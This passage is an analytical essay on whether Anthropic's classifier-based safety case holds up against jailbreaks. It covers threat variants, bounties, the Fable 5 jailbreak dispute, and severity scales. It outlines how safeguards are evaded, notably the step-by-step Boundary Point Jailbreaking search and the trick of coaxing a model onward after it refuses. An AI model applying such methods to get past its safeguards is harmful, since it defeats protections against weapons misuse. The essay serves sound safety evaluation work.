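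The same share of days can also help an attacker more or less, depending on how the days are spaced. One day in ten is about 36 days a year. If those days come in a row, a novice gets five weeks of uninterrupted help, which is more useful for a project that needs steady advice than the same number of days scattered through the year.

Anthropic decided in advance that it would treat an output classifier outage that let harmful answers through as worse than a public jailbreak. It expected such outages to be rare. The gap in screening on its contractors' platforms opened that same month and lasted eleven months.

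### The eight threat variants of February 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic was claiming that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible". It argued that its weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, could add little to the risk even if attackers had full access to them. Its stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had classifiers, and for these it listed eight "threat variants", or ways in which an attacker might still get lasting help.

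| Variant | How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's main reason for thinking the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a public universal jailbreak | It knew of none since May 2025 |
| 2 | Discovers a private one | Extensive red teaming finds few, and most make the model much less capable |
| 3 | Gets a private one from someone else | Everyone who has it must keep it secret, and a large purchase risks detection |
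| 4 | Exploits a trusted user's exemption | It vets these users, monitors their usage and watches for leaked keys |
| 5 | Steals the model | Its security would stop most attackers |
| 6 | Uses a copy that another thief has shared | The thief would also have to share it without Anthropic shutting it down |
| 7 | Redacted | Redacted |
| 8 | Does none of the above, for example by asking about harmless-looking subjects | It designed the classifiers to limit such tactics |

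The 2025 report had seven variants, ending with the same catch-all. The catch-all makes the list complete by definition, since it includes every route the other variants leave out. But Anthropic's reason for dismissing it covers only harmless-looking questions. The contractors whose traffic no classifier screened didn't need a jailbreak, a stolen model or a trusted user's exemption. Their route therefore belonged in the catch-all if it belonged anywhere, and a well-designed classifier couldn't block it because no classifier saw the traffic. A catch-all can support a safety case only if the evidence covers the whole category, such as a check of all the model's traffic against the classifier's records.

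Anthropic tested for uneven coverage by regularly sending identical prompts to its own service and to the versions of its models on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and checking that all three blocked the same content. This is a good way to find a fault on a known route, but the test did not include the contractors' platforms.

Anthropic has presumably identified the redacted variant and may have a good answer to it, but readers have to take both on trust. An outside reviewer with the full text could help. According to The Next Web, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand such a review of Anthropic's risk reports, but had not done so by August.

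Anthropic discusses the variants one at a time and never considers their combined probability. If seven independent variants each have a 5% chance of working for some attacker, the chance that at least one will work is about 30%. A low overall rating could still be right, because an attacker who gets help is still far from causing a catastrophe. But the rating needs an argument about the combined probability, and calling each variant unlikely doesn't provide one.

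Small risks can add up quickly across many exemptions. In February, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had one. Anthropic also offered US government users with security clearances a version that didn't require the classifiers. If each of 10,000 accounts had a one in 10,000 chance per year of having its credentials leaked, the chance of at least one leak a year would be 63%. In November 2025, Anthropic tightened the process by granting exemptions to individual employees instead of whole organisations, and it expected to grant more over time. It called misuse of exemptions "unlikely" in 2025 and "unlikely, though not implausible" in 2026.

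### Does silence mean that there are no jailbreaks?

In the nine months to February 2026, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its classifiers, so the forecast had held as far as the company could tell. This is fairly convincing evidence that no public one existed, because Anthropic defines public jailbreaks as ones that a person can readily find by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak".

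Nine months is a short record, though, and by the rule of three it is consistent with an average of up to one public jailbreak every three months. If each took a month to fix, a public jailbreak would be available a third of the time, which is more than the forecast allows. The record therefore supports the forecast for the future only if Anthropic can fix jailbreaks quickly.

The evidence on how quickly jailbreaks are fixed then got worse. Anthropic admitted that the jailbreaks it learned of privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It gave no times and was still working on the most recent one. It may well fix a published jailbreak faster, since its response depends partly on whether the jailbreak is public. It also weighs the resources a fix requires and the effect on legitimate users, which the experiment with rapid retraining largely left out.

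Slow fixes for privately reported jailbreaks matter most when an attacker discovers a jailbreak alone. In 2025, Anthropic argued that such an attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and hobbyists did, because the company would fix it once it learned of it. But if a fix takes six weeks, an attacker who discovers the same jailbreak a month after a bounty hunter reports it still has about two weeks to use it.

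The 2026 version also argues that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for a known one may also stop others that nobody has found. This is plausible, and Anthropic could test it by training a new classifier on some of the bounty's jailbreaks and checking how many of the rest it blocks. If it blocked nearly all of them, that would be direct evidence about unlisted failure modes.

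#### Black markets

Anthropic pays specialist companies to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks for sale. They had found no universal ones, but Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say whether this "reflects a lack of jailbreaks or a failure to access the spaces". Finding none is stronger evidence of a lack of jailbreaks if the searchers were likely to find any that were for sale.

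Suppose that before the search, there was a 30% chance that somebody was selling a jailbreak. If the searchers would notice 90% of such sales, finding nothing reduces the chance to 4%. If they would notice only 20%, the chance is still 26%, so finding nothing is weak evidence. Anthropic could measure the share of sales that searchers notice by having someone offer decoy jailbreaks in private forums and counting how many the searchers report.

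Anthropic's bounty supports a better argument. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, so anyone who bought one for less could profit by reporting it. A seller who wants the jailbreak to keep working must therefore charge more or find buyers who will keep quiet. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model, who has less than $30,000, could not afford the higher price. The argument is weakened because Anthropic pays only approved participants who sign a confidentiality agreement, and a criminal may be unwilling to apply.

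It is also uncertain whether the bounty attracts enough skilled people. In 2025, when the top payment was $26,000, Anthropic calculated that someone who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour, but this again counts only people who succeed. At 925 hours per success, average pay is $28 an hour, or $49 at the newer rate. Skilled participants can expect more than that average, and over 100 people a month were taking part, so the rewards seem high enough to keep a crowd interested, but they may not attract the few experts who could earn more elsewhere.

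Anthropic also argued in 2025 that few people had a reason to look for jailbreaks, because the classifiers blocked a narrow range of subjects and legitimate users could apply for exemptions. That argument is less convincing now, because Anthropic also runs classifiers for cybersecurity, and thezvi describes the biology classifiers that came with the model Mythos 5 as "draconian". The more harmless work a classifier blocks, the more people with harmless aims will look for a way past it, and some will publish what they find.

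#### Attackers who tell nobody

Through bounties, outside testers and searches of black markets, a company can learn about jailbreaks that someone reports, publishes or sells. An attacker who does none of these leaves traces only in the conversations. The 2025 plan covered such attackers with offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards, when speed matters less. Anthropic thought this monitoring might also measure how often people discover jailbreaks, which it needs for its forecast.

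By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough. This may have been a sensible use of staff time, since monitoring doesn't help if it produces thousands of doubtful alerts. But it weakened the one listed source that could have revealed an attacker who kept quiet, so finding nothing through the other sources became weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

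Anthropic still looks for misuse, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. These cases show that Anthropic catches some of the people responsible for misuse, but not what share of them.

### Do eight questions represent a domain?

Participants in the bounty may test only eight harmful biological questions. They try to find one method that gets informative answers to all eight, and an automated grader decides whether they have succeeded. A small fixed set keeps the programme manageable and limits the spread of dangerous information, but it has to represent everything an attacker might ask.

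Eight questions are enough to recognise a very strong jailbreak. If a method gets answers to all eight, and they are a random sample of the domain, we can be 95% confident that it works on at least 69% of the domain. But the test is more likely to miss a weaker jailbreak that is still useful. A method that works on 80% of questions has only a 17% chance of getting answers to all eight. Someone who needs 60 answers would get about 48 of them with it and could try rewording the other questions.

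Anthropic partly deals with this by paying smaller amounts for jailbreaks that work on only some of the questions, so it has a good chance of hearing about them. Its count of universal jailbreaks could still look reassuring while several partial ones are in use, so a safety case should report both counts.

There is also no reason to think the eight questions are a random sample. Anthropic monitors participants' attempts and can train on them, whereas the company in Clymer and colleagues' example keeps the bounty separate from the people who build the safeguards. Training on the attempts makes the classifiers stronger, but if the questions stay the same, the classifiers may improve more on those eight than on the rest of the domain. The bounty results would then make them look better than they are. A developer could get both stronger classifiers and a more reliable test by training on one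 set of questions and occasionally testing the bounty's best methods on another set that the classifier's builders have never seen.

Anthropic's tests of coverage used more questions. In 2025, the new classifiers blocked every prompt or answer from an internal trial in which people planned a biological attack. They blocked 72.3% of a public set of virology questions and 64.6% of a broader set on hazardous subjects. Both sets leave out the most dangerous material, so a question that wasn't blocked may be a miss or a correct decision to let it through, and it is hard to tell which. The perfect score comes from material that Anthropic wrote or collected itself, so it can't show whether the company's idea of the domain is too narrow. Anthropic acknowledges that it assumes attackers are interested in the uses its rules are built around, and describes those rules as quite broad.

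### What if a few days of help are enough?

Most of the argument depends on the premise that a non-expert needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. That premise is the reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks and for accepting that one may work for a day or two. If an attacker can get what they need in a single session, they can wait for a day when a jailbreak works, even if it works only one day in ten.

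Anthropic acknowledges this. It wrote in both 2025 and 2026 that a novice might be able to obtain a detailed plan quickly and then carry it out without further help, and that it could not take a confident view. It gives three replies:

- Someone with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from steady advice than from one conversation.
- The classifiers try to block all harmful uses, including those that need only brief help.
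- Many jailbreaks make the model less capable, often very much so.

The reply about steady advice is probably true, but it only compares two kinds of help. Long access can be much more useful than short access while short access is still dangerous. Anthropic's own trials suggest that a lot can happen in two days. Participants had that long to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the results:

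| Help available | Average score |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without safeguards | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4, without safeguards | 63% |

In the trial, people with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. They may have asked dozens of questions, but they didn't need weeks to do it. However, every plan contained critical failures that would have stopped it from working, and carrying out a plan in a laboratory is harder than writing one. The trial is therefore consistent with Anthropic's view that novices need help throughout the project. It also shows that a jailbreak that works for a weekend could make a novice's plan much better.

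The trial also helps to show how much protection the classifiers provide. In February 2026, Sonnet 4 was still sold without them. An attacker who can't get past the classifiers around a stronger model can use a weaker model that has none, so the classifiers prevent only the extra help the stronger model would give.

Anthropic tested its claim about reduced capability in a similar trial with three groups of eight novices. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Anthropic found no significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. This was despite the jailbreak group having an extra day because of technical problems.

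That result is strong for one jailbreak, but Anthropic says not to assume that it applies to all jailbreaks. With eight people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit compared with using the internet.

Anthropic's other evidence for reduced capability is weaker. In the public challenge, answers from successful jailbreaks contained, on average, about 69% as many of the expected details as answers from a model without safeguards. But participants moved on to the next question once they reached the passing score, so the figure mostly reflects where Anthropic set that score. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers were more detailed than those from the model without safeguards.

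The forecast also depends on this point, because it counts only "highly effective" jailbreaks. Anthropic noted in 2025 that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak reduces the model's abilities enough to fall outside that category. In a later proposal for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed framework for describing their severity. Without a fixed definition, the company could honestly classify a borderline case either way, which would make the forecast harder to prove wrong.

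#### Attackers who are already experts

People with training need less help, and some of them misuse these models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. This doesn't establish that they intended to build a weapon or got past a classifier, but it makes it harder to treat novices as the only attackers who matter.

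thezvi disputes a reason that Anthropic gave in August 2026 for discounting brief help. The company argued that models have poor strategic judgement, so nobody is likely to gain much from a single interaction. thezvi answers that the attacker's problem may be tactical, or a missing piece of specific knowledge. A model that is bad at choosing between plans can still explain why a particular laboratory step keeps failing.

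Anthropic could test how much a few answers help by letting trained biologists ask a small number of questions and measuring how much the answers help them with a harmless but similarly difficult task. If five answers help nearly as much as fifty, evidence about universal jailbreaks won't be enough, and the safety case will also have to put a limit on the classifier's single misses.

### What changed in August 2026

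Section 4 of the August Risk Report kept most of the argument. According to thezvi, its discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier reports. The risk rating rose because of the coverage gap, not because of new evidence about how hard the classifiers are to evade.

New evidence about who finds jailbreaks weakens the argument about attackers who discover one alone. In February, Anthropic reasoned that even fairly extensive red teaming had found only a limited number. thezvi concludes from the report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other channels. If one outside group finds many more than the rest, the earlier number partly reflected how limited the search was. thezvi also doubts that the institute is anywhere near the upper limit of what is possible.

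Some of the institute's advantage may come from better access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers the classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came and refine it. CAISI is the institute's American counterpart. During critical phases, the testers and the company were in touch daily. A real attacker would have neither the scores nor the contact with the company, so the institute's results may overstate how quickly an outsider could find the same weaknesses.

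The bounty may still be a fair imitation of a real attack if access explains the difference, but it is too weak a test if skill does, because an equally skilled attacker could exist. Anthropic could find out which it is by giving some of its best bounty hunters the same scores and contacts, then comparing what they find.

The answer also affects how we should interpret Anthropic's October announcement that its automated red-teaming had caught up with its bounty participants. This was an improvement, but the institute had already set a higher standard. A safety case should compare the developer's search with the best one available.

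The August report is also relevant to the argument's limits when applied to weapons that don't exist yet. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now says its models may provide significant uplift to people who might develop novel weapons, though not enough to reach its revised threshold for that risk. In February, Anthropic described those people as moderately resourced groups, including teams backed by experts, and mentioned classifiers as a possible future safeguard against them. Such a team would need fewer basic explanations than a novice and could pay a specialist to find a jailbreak. Anthropic would therefore need new evidence on how much help these teams need and how long they could keep a jailbreak secret. Its tests with novices provide little information about either.

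### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind structure the argument

Anthropic lists the routes an attacker might take, whereas the example claims in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are organized by the barriers an attacker meets: robustness, monitoring and trusted access. A jailbreak counts against the robustness claim whether it is public, private or purchased, so the argument doesn't have to list every route. But this structure also makes it easier to overlook a route that meets no barrier. Anthropic's catch-all at least includes such a route in the argument, although the company didn't offer suitable evidence for it.

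If a jailbreak succeeds, Anthropic can still argue that it won't last or won't be good enough for a long project. OpenAI's claim that users "cannot" extract the capability makes no exception for such jailbreaks, so OpenAI has to rely on monitoring instead. Its argument therefore depends more on checks of real conversations, a kind of evidence that Anthropic was relying on less by February 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have to plan for successful jailbreaks, because Davies and his team at the UK institute have jailbroken every leading model they tested. OpenAI needs to show how often its monitoring catches people using a working jailbreak. Anthropic needs to show how long a working jailbreak lasts, and could start by publishing its repair times.

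Google DeepMind's framework doesn't define an adequate safety case, so it's unclear whether the company would have to answer the questions that Anthropic's argument raises: how many answers an attacker needs, how long a jailbreak keeps working and who has looked for one.

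## What should happen to the argument when a jailbreak is found?

A safety case for a classifier should acknowledge that people will find jailbreaks, so finding one doesn't automatically refute it. If the developer estimated that a jailbreak would take hundreds of expert hours and one took 300, the result supports the case. But a developer who can explain away every jailbreak like this isn't claiming anything, so the developer has to state beforehand which findings would count against the case. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had not agreed on such a rule, and they spent 18 days deciding what to do about one jailbreak while customers had no access to Claude Fable 5.

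### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The safety of Fable 5, the public version, therefore depended heavily on its safeguards.

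Almost immediately, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's classifiers and posted screenshots on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models. The company said it had found no sign that anyone had got seriously harmful content past the classifiers, which run separately from the model. It added that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was publicly available general information.

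The dispute over Pliny's jailbreak of Fable 5 is mostly about what Anthropic had promised. The jailbreak disproved any claim that the model would refuse, but screenshots of public information are weak evidence against a claim that the classifiers stop the model from giving dangerous help.

The second finding, which was harder to dismiss, came from researchers at Amazon. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone.

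Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the finding came from a "highly credible trusted partner". These descriptions could both be true, since the first is about how much the technique unlocks and the second is about who reported it, but we can't judge from either how much an attacker would gain.

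Anthropic then tried to answer that by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic named, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because testing it on easy tasks doesn't show that it would fail on harder ones. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities. The most convincing support for this would be a test of the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find.

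Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the commerce secretary said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

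Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the fix was a single filter tuned to one technique. The 99% figure therefore describes a failure mode that was already listed. It doesn't change the estimate for unlisted ones, which presumably also worried the people who wanted the model withdrawn.

The classifier may also have blocked the wrong thing. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes an assessment that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders constantly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and on this view no developer can remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at repairing software. If so, the finding partly reflects a disagreement about what the classifier should block, which retraining can't settle.

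### When does a breach stay within the safety margin?

Anthropic's main defence was that the Amazon technique had reached only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. It had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Letting through a probably harmless request doesn't contradict a safety case that claims the classifier stops harmful ones.

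In the invented example below, the classifier blocks any request that scores 0.3 or more, but the developer considers a request harmful only if it scores above 0.5. A jailbreak disguises a request so that it scores lower.

| Request | Undisguised | Weak disguise (−0.15) | Strong disguise (−0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably harmless, within the margin | 0.40, block | 0.25, pass | 0.05, pass |
| Harmful | 0.60, block | 0.45, block | 0.25, pass |
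| Extremely harmful | 0.90, block | 0.75, block | 0.55, block |

The margin lets the classifier block the weakly disguised harmful request, which would have got through with a threshold of 0.5. But both disguises get the probably harmless request through, so we can't tell from a report of that request alone which kind of disguise somebody has found. The developer has to apply the disguise to harmful requests as well and check how far their scores fall. This takes many requests, because real disguises don't lower every score by the same amount.

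Small breaches also help attackers make progress. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. At first, the safeguards refuse every harmful prompt in a batch, so the attacker can't tell what to change. The attacker adds random distortion to the prompts until some get through, then uses the share that passes as a score. The attacker adjusts the attack text to raise the score and gradually removes the distortion, ending up with text that gets the original prompts through. The search depends on partial successes, so a developer shouldn't ignore a series of them.

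The defence is easy to misuse because the developer draws the line. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Block a large share, as a safety margin |
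| Benign | Debugging; fixing a known flaw | Allow, apart from false alarms |

By this list, the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report belong in the margin. The exploit code is less clear, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and makes no exception for exploits that other models can write, although it makes one for flaws that other models can find. The code was probably harmless in practice, since even Haiku 4.5 could produce it. But a literal reading of the list puts this one output outside the margin, and Anthropic counted the whole episode as a minor breach.

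Anthropic had said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously, so it didn't invent the margin afterwards, but a reader can't check where the edge of that margin was on 9 June. To make this checkable, a developer could sort a few hundred example requests into categories before release and leave a copy with an outside body such as CAISI. When someone reports a jailbreak, people who don't know what it achieved would sort the new requests by the same rules. The definition also needs a date and a list of comparison models, because "flaws that other models can find" covers more flaws every month.

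### What evidence does a narrower margin need?

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail with expert advice, retrained the classifier, and on 7 August narrowed what it blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

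This helps people asking about their lab results, but the number measures false alarms. A classifier that never fired would cut fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate. The omission matters because Anthropic's own assessment is that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biology that they couldn't find elsewhere.

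A developer in this position could run the old and new classifiers side by side on live traffic, with only the old one able to block requests. The requests on which they disagree are the ones the change affects. Suppose the old version flags 10,000 biology requests a day and the new one flags 1,500 of the same requests. If staff read a random 300 of the 8,500 that would now reach the stronger model and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, there could still be up to 85 harmful ones a day. To bring that upper limit below one a day, they would have to read about 25,500 requests, or three days' worth, and again find nothing harmful. Another model could do a first pass to reduce the reading.

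Ordinary traffic contains few attackers, so the developer also needs to repeat the jailbreak tests. The most useful attacks to repeat are those that previously reached the margin but went no further. In the table of disguises, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 turns the weak disguise from a minor breach into a harmful one, although the attacker has learned nothing new. A better classifier may make up for this by giving harmful requests higher scores, but the developer has to show that it does. The tests also need new attacks, because attackers will adapt to the new boundary.

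After the June episode, Anthropic promised to share safeguards that it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that government partners can test them independently. Safeguards that the company relaxes for its customers' benefit should be shared for testing at least as readily. Users are unlikely to complain when a classifier blocks less, so outsiders have less reason to examine the change.

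### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic also drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
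- Breadth: how many distinct tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill in using language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if there is no quick fix or if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

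Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the level high. The same model behaviour today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix immediately. It is awkward for a safety case, because the same jailbreak is rated less severe as competitors release more dangerous models, even though the world is no safer. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the Amazon technique scores zero on the first axis, which makes the other three irrelevant. The rating then depends entirely on whether assessors tried the technique on hard enough tasks.

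Discoverability causes a different problem because its score can jump from the lowest to the highest as soon as somebody posts the technique. A safety case should therefore also record the level that a secret jailbreak would have if it became public.

CNAS proposes a rival set of axes for the US government to use:

| What assessors judge | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks |
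| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it survives long conversations and agentic work | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth seems worth adding, since a jailbreak that works for one answer is of limited use to someone who wants an AI agent to run a whole cyberattack. The larger disagreement is over who should score jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess the risk. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports Anthropic's scale but objects that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to understate the severity. It calls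 for an independent clearinghouse to grade them instead. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and reports that companies listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are.

Companies have since moved closer to agreeing on how to rate jailbreaks. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system with criteria close to Anthropic's. The system resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026). It is still a proposal from companies, and a common score wouldn't commit a government to any particular response.

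Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon. SSVC is a decision tree that ends in an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or at the next scheduled update. A safety case needs something closer to SSVC, because a score of 3 is of little use unless everyone knows what the developer must do in response. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying mitigations immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one already being used to devastate power grids or banks, but it has set no deadline for the confirmation.

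### Does fixing jailbreaks leave fewer to find?

Fixing a jailbreak may not make the next one harder to find, though developers often assume it does. Software engineers had assumed the same about security flaws when Rescorla (2005) examined the record in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* If people were using up a limited supply of flaws, the rate of discovery in a given program should fall over time, but Rescorla could not rule out that it stayed constant for years. If the rate does stay constant, a fix helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw.

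Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happens. Ablon and Bogart, in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws their holders had kept secret. Outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws per year, and the exploits lasted almost seven years on average. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used public records of more than 4,000 flaws and found that at least two parties independently discovered 15 to 20% of them within a year. The difference may come partly from the samples, since people who stockpile exploits probably prefer flaws others will overlook.

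Both rates are low. Even at 20% a year, a secret flaw has about a 95% chance of staying secret for three months. If jailbreaks behave similarly, Anthropic can't count on its bounty hunters to find a lone attacker's jailbreak before the attacker has finished using it.

Jailbreaks may overlap more than software flaws do, because attackers draw on the same public collection of tricks and retraining can stop similar attacks, whereas a software patch usually fixes one flaw. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) retrained safeguards on one example of each of several jailbreak strategies. Attack success rates fell by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks and more than 15 for less similar ones. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from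 a few examples.

However, fixing a whole class of jailbreaks still only addresses a class the developer knows about. An attacker with an automated search such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking can run it again after each fix, and the UK institute expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had fixed the first ones. A developer can measure whether a fix helped with unlisted failures by giving the same testers the same tools and timing how long they take to find the next jailbreak. If the first took six hours and the next takes seven, the fix removed only one of a great many jailbreaks, but it did much more if the next takes sixty hours.

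The overlap between testers also gives a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks remain. Suppose one team finds 20, a second team working separately finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's jailbreaks, so it probably found about a third of all jailbreaks, which puts the total at about 60. Together the teams found 30, so about 30 remain. If only one jailbreak had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 300.

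Biologists estimate fish populations this way, and their estimates are usually too low because both teams tend to catch the same easy-to-catch fish. As with Good–Turing estimates, the result also depends on which jailbreaks count as the same. Companies with bounties already receive duplicate reports, so they could publish a rediscovery rate without running new tests.

### What to decide before anyone finds a jailbreak

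In most industries, engineers revise a safety case after a major change or at fixed intervals. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed *Dynamic Safety Cases*, which engineers update continually using data from the running system. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapts the idea by linking claims to measurable indicators, so when an indicator crosses its limit, the developer can trace which parts of the argument to revise. For a classifier, the indicators could include the hours of ongoing testing per jailbreak found, the median repair time and the share of traffic the classifier did not score.

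The example rules below are for a model that could help novices with biological weapons. The figures are invented, and a model that could help with cyberattacks would need much shorter time limits.

| Finding | Claim to reopen | Time for repair | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach that stays within the safety margin | None, unless there are more than five in a month | Next scheduled retraining | Reopen the claim that evasion is hard |
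| Jailbreak for one harmful task | Evasion is hard | 7 days | Send all such requests to a weaker model |
| Universal jailbreak, reported privately | Evasion is hard and costly | 3 days | Send the whole subject to a weaker model |
| Universal jailbreak, public | Evasion is hard and costly; repairs are timely | None: send the whole subject to a weaker model at once | Suspend access if rerouting fails |
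| Traffic that no classifier screened | The classifier runs on all relevant traffic | None: close the route at once | Suspend the product |
| Serious misuse by an unknown method | All of them | None: restrict the subject at once | Suspend access until staff identify the method |

The company should base its repair times on the risk estimate and subtract the time that jailbreaks typically circulate before it hears of them. If a simulation like Clymer and colleagues' allows 30 days and that delay is 12 days, staff have 18 days left for the repair.

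A classifier that reroutes a whole subject still lets customers use the model for everything else, as they could when Fable 5 launched with biology rerouted. A developer can keep one ready and switch to it while staff work on a repair. If Anthropic and the government had agreed in advance on a similar fallback for cybersecurity, they might have avoided the 18 days when no one had access. CNAS also lists responses between patching and a complete shutdown, such as limiting access to people with a verified identity.

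The developer also has to decide what counts as a repair. Blocking the reported technique isn't enough, because the jailbreak is also evidence about the search that missed it. If 3,000 hours of testing had found nothing, the developer could claim a rate of at most one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If the test finds one at the end, that limit rises to about one per 640 hours, and only new hours of testing on the retrained classifier, not the retraining itself, can lower it. Until then, the safety case should use the worse figure, and if it fails with that figure, the restriction should stay.

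These rules have no effect unless developers receive reports of jailbreaks and read them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. But its bounty programme for biological and chemical weapons forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even after the company has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that such agreements don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. A developer could therefore keep relying on a safety case when a competitor already has evidence that would justify reopening it.

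## How confident can anyone be in the whole argument?

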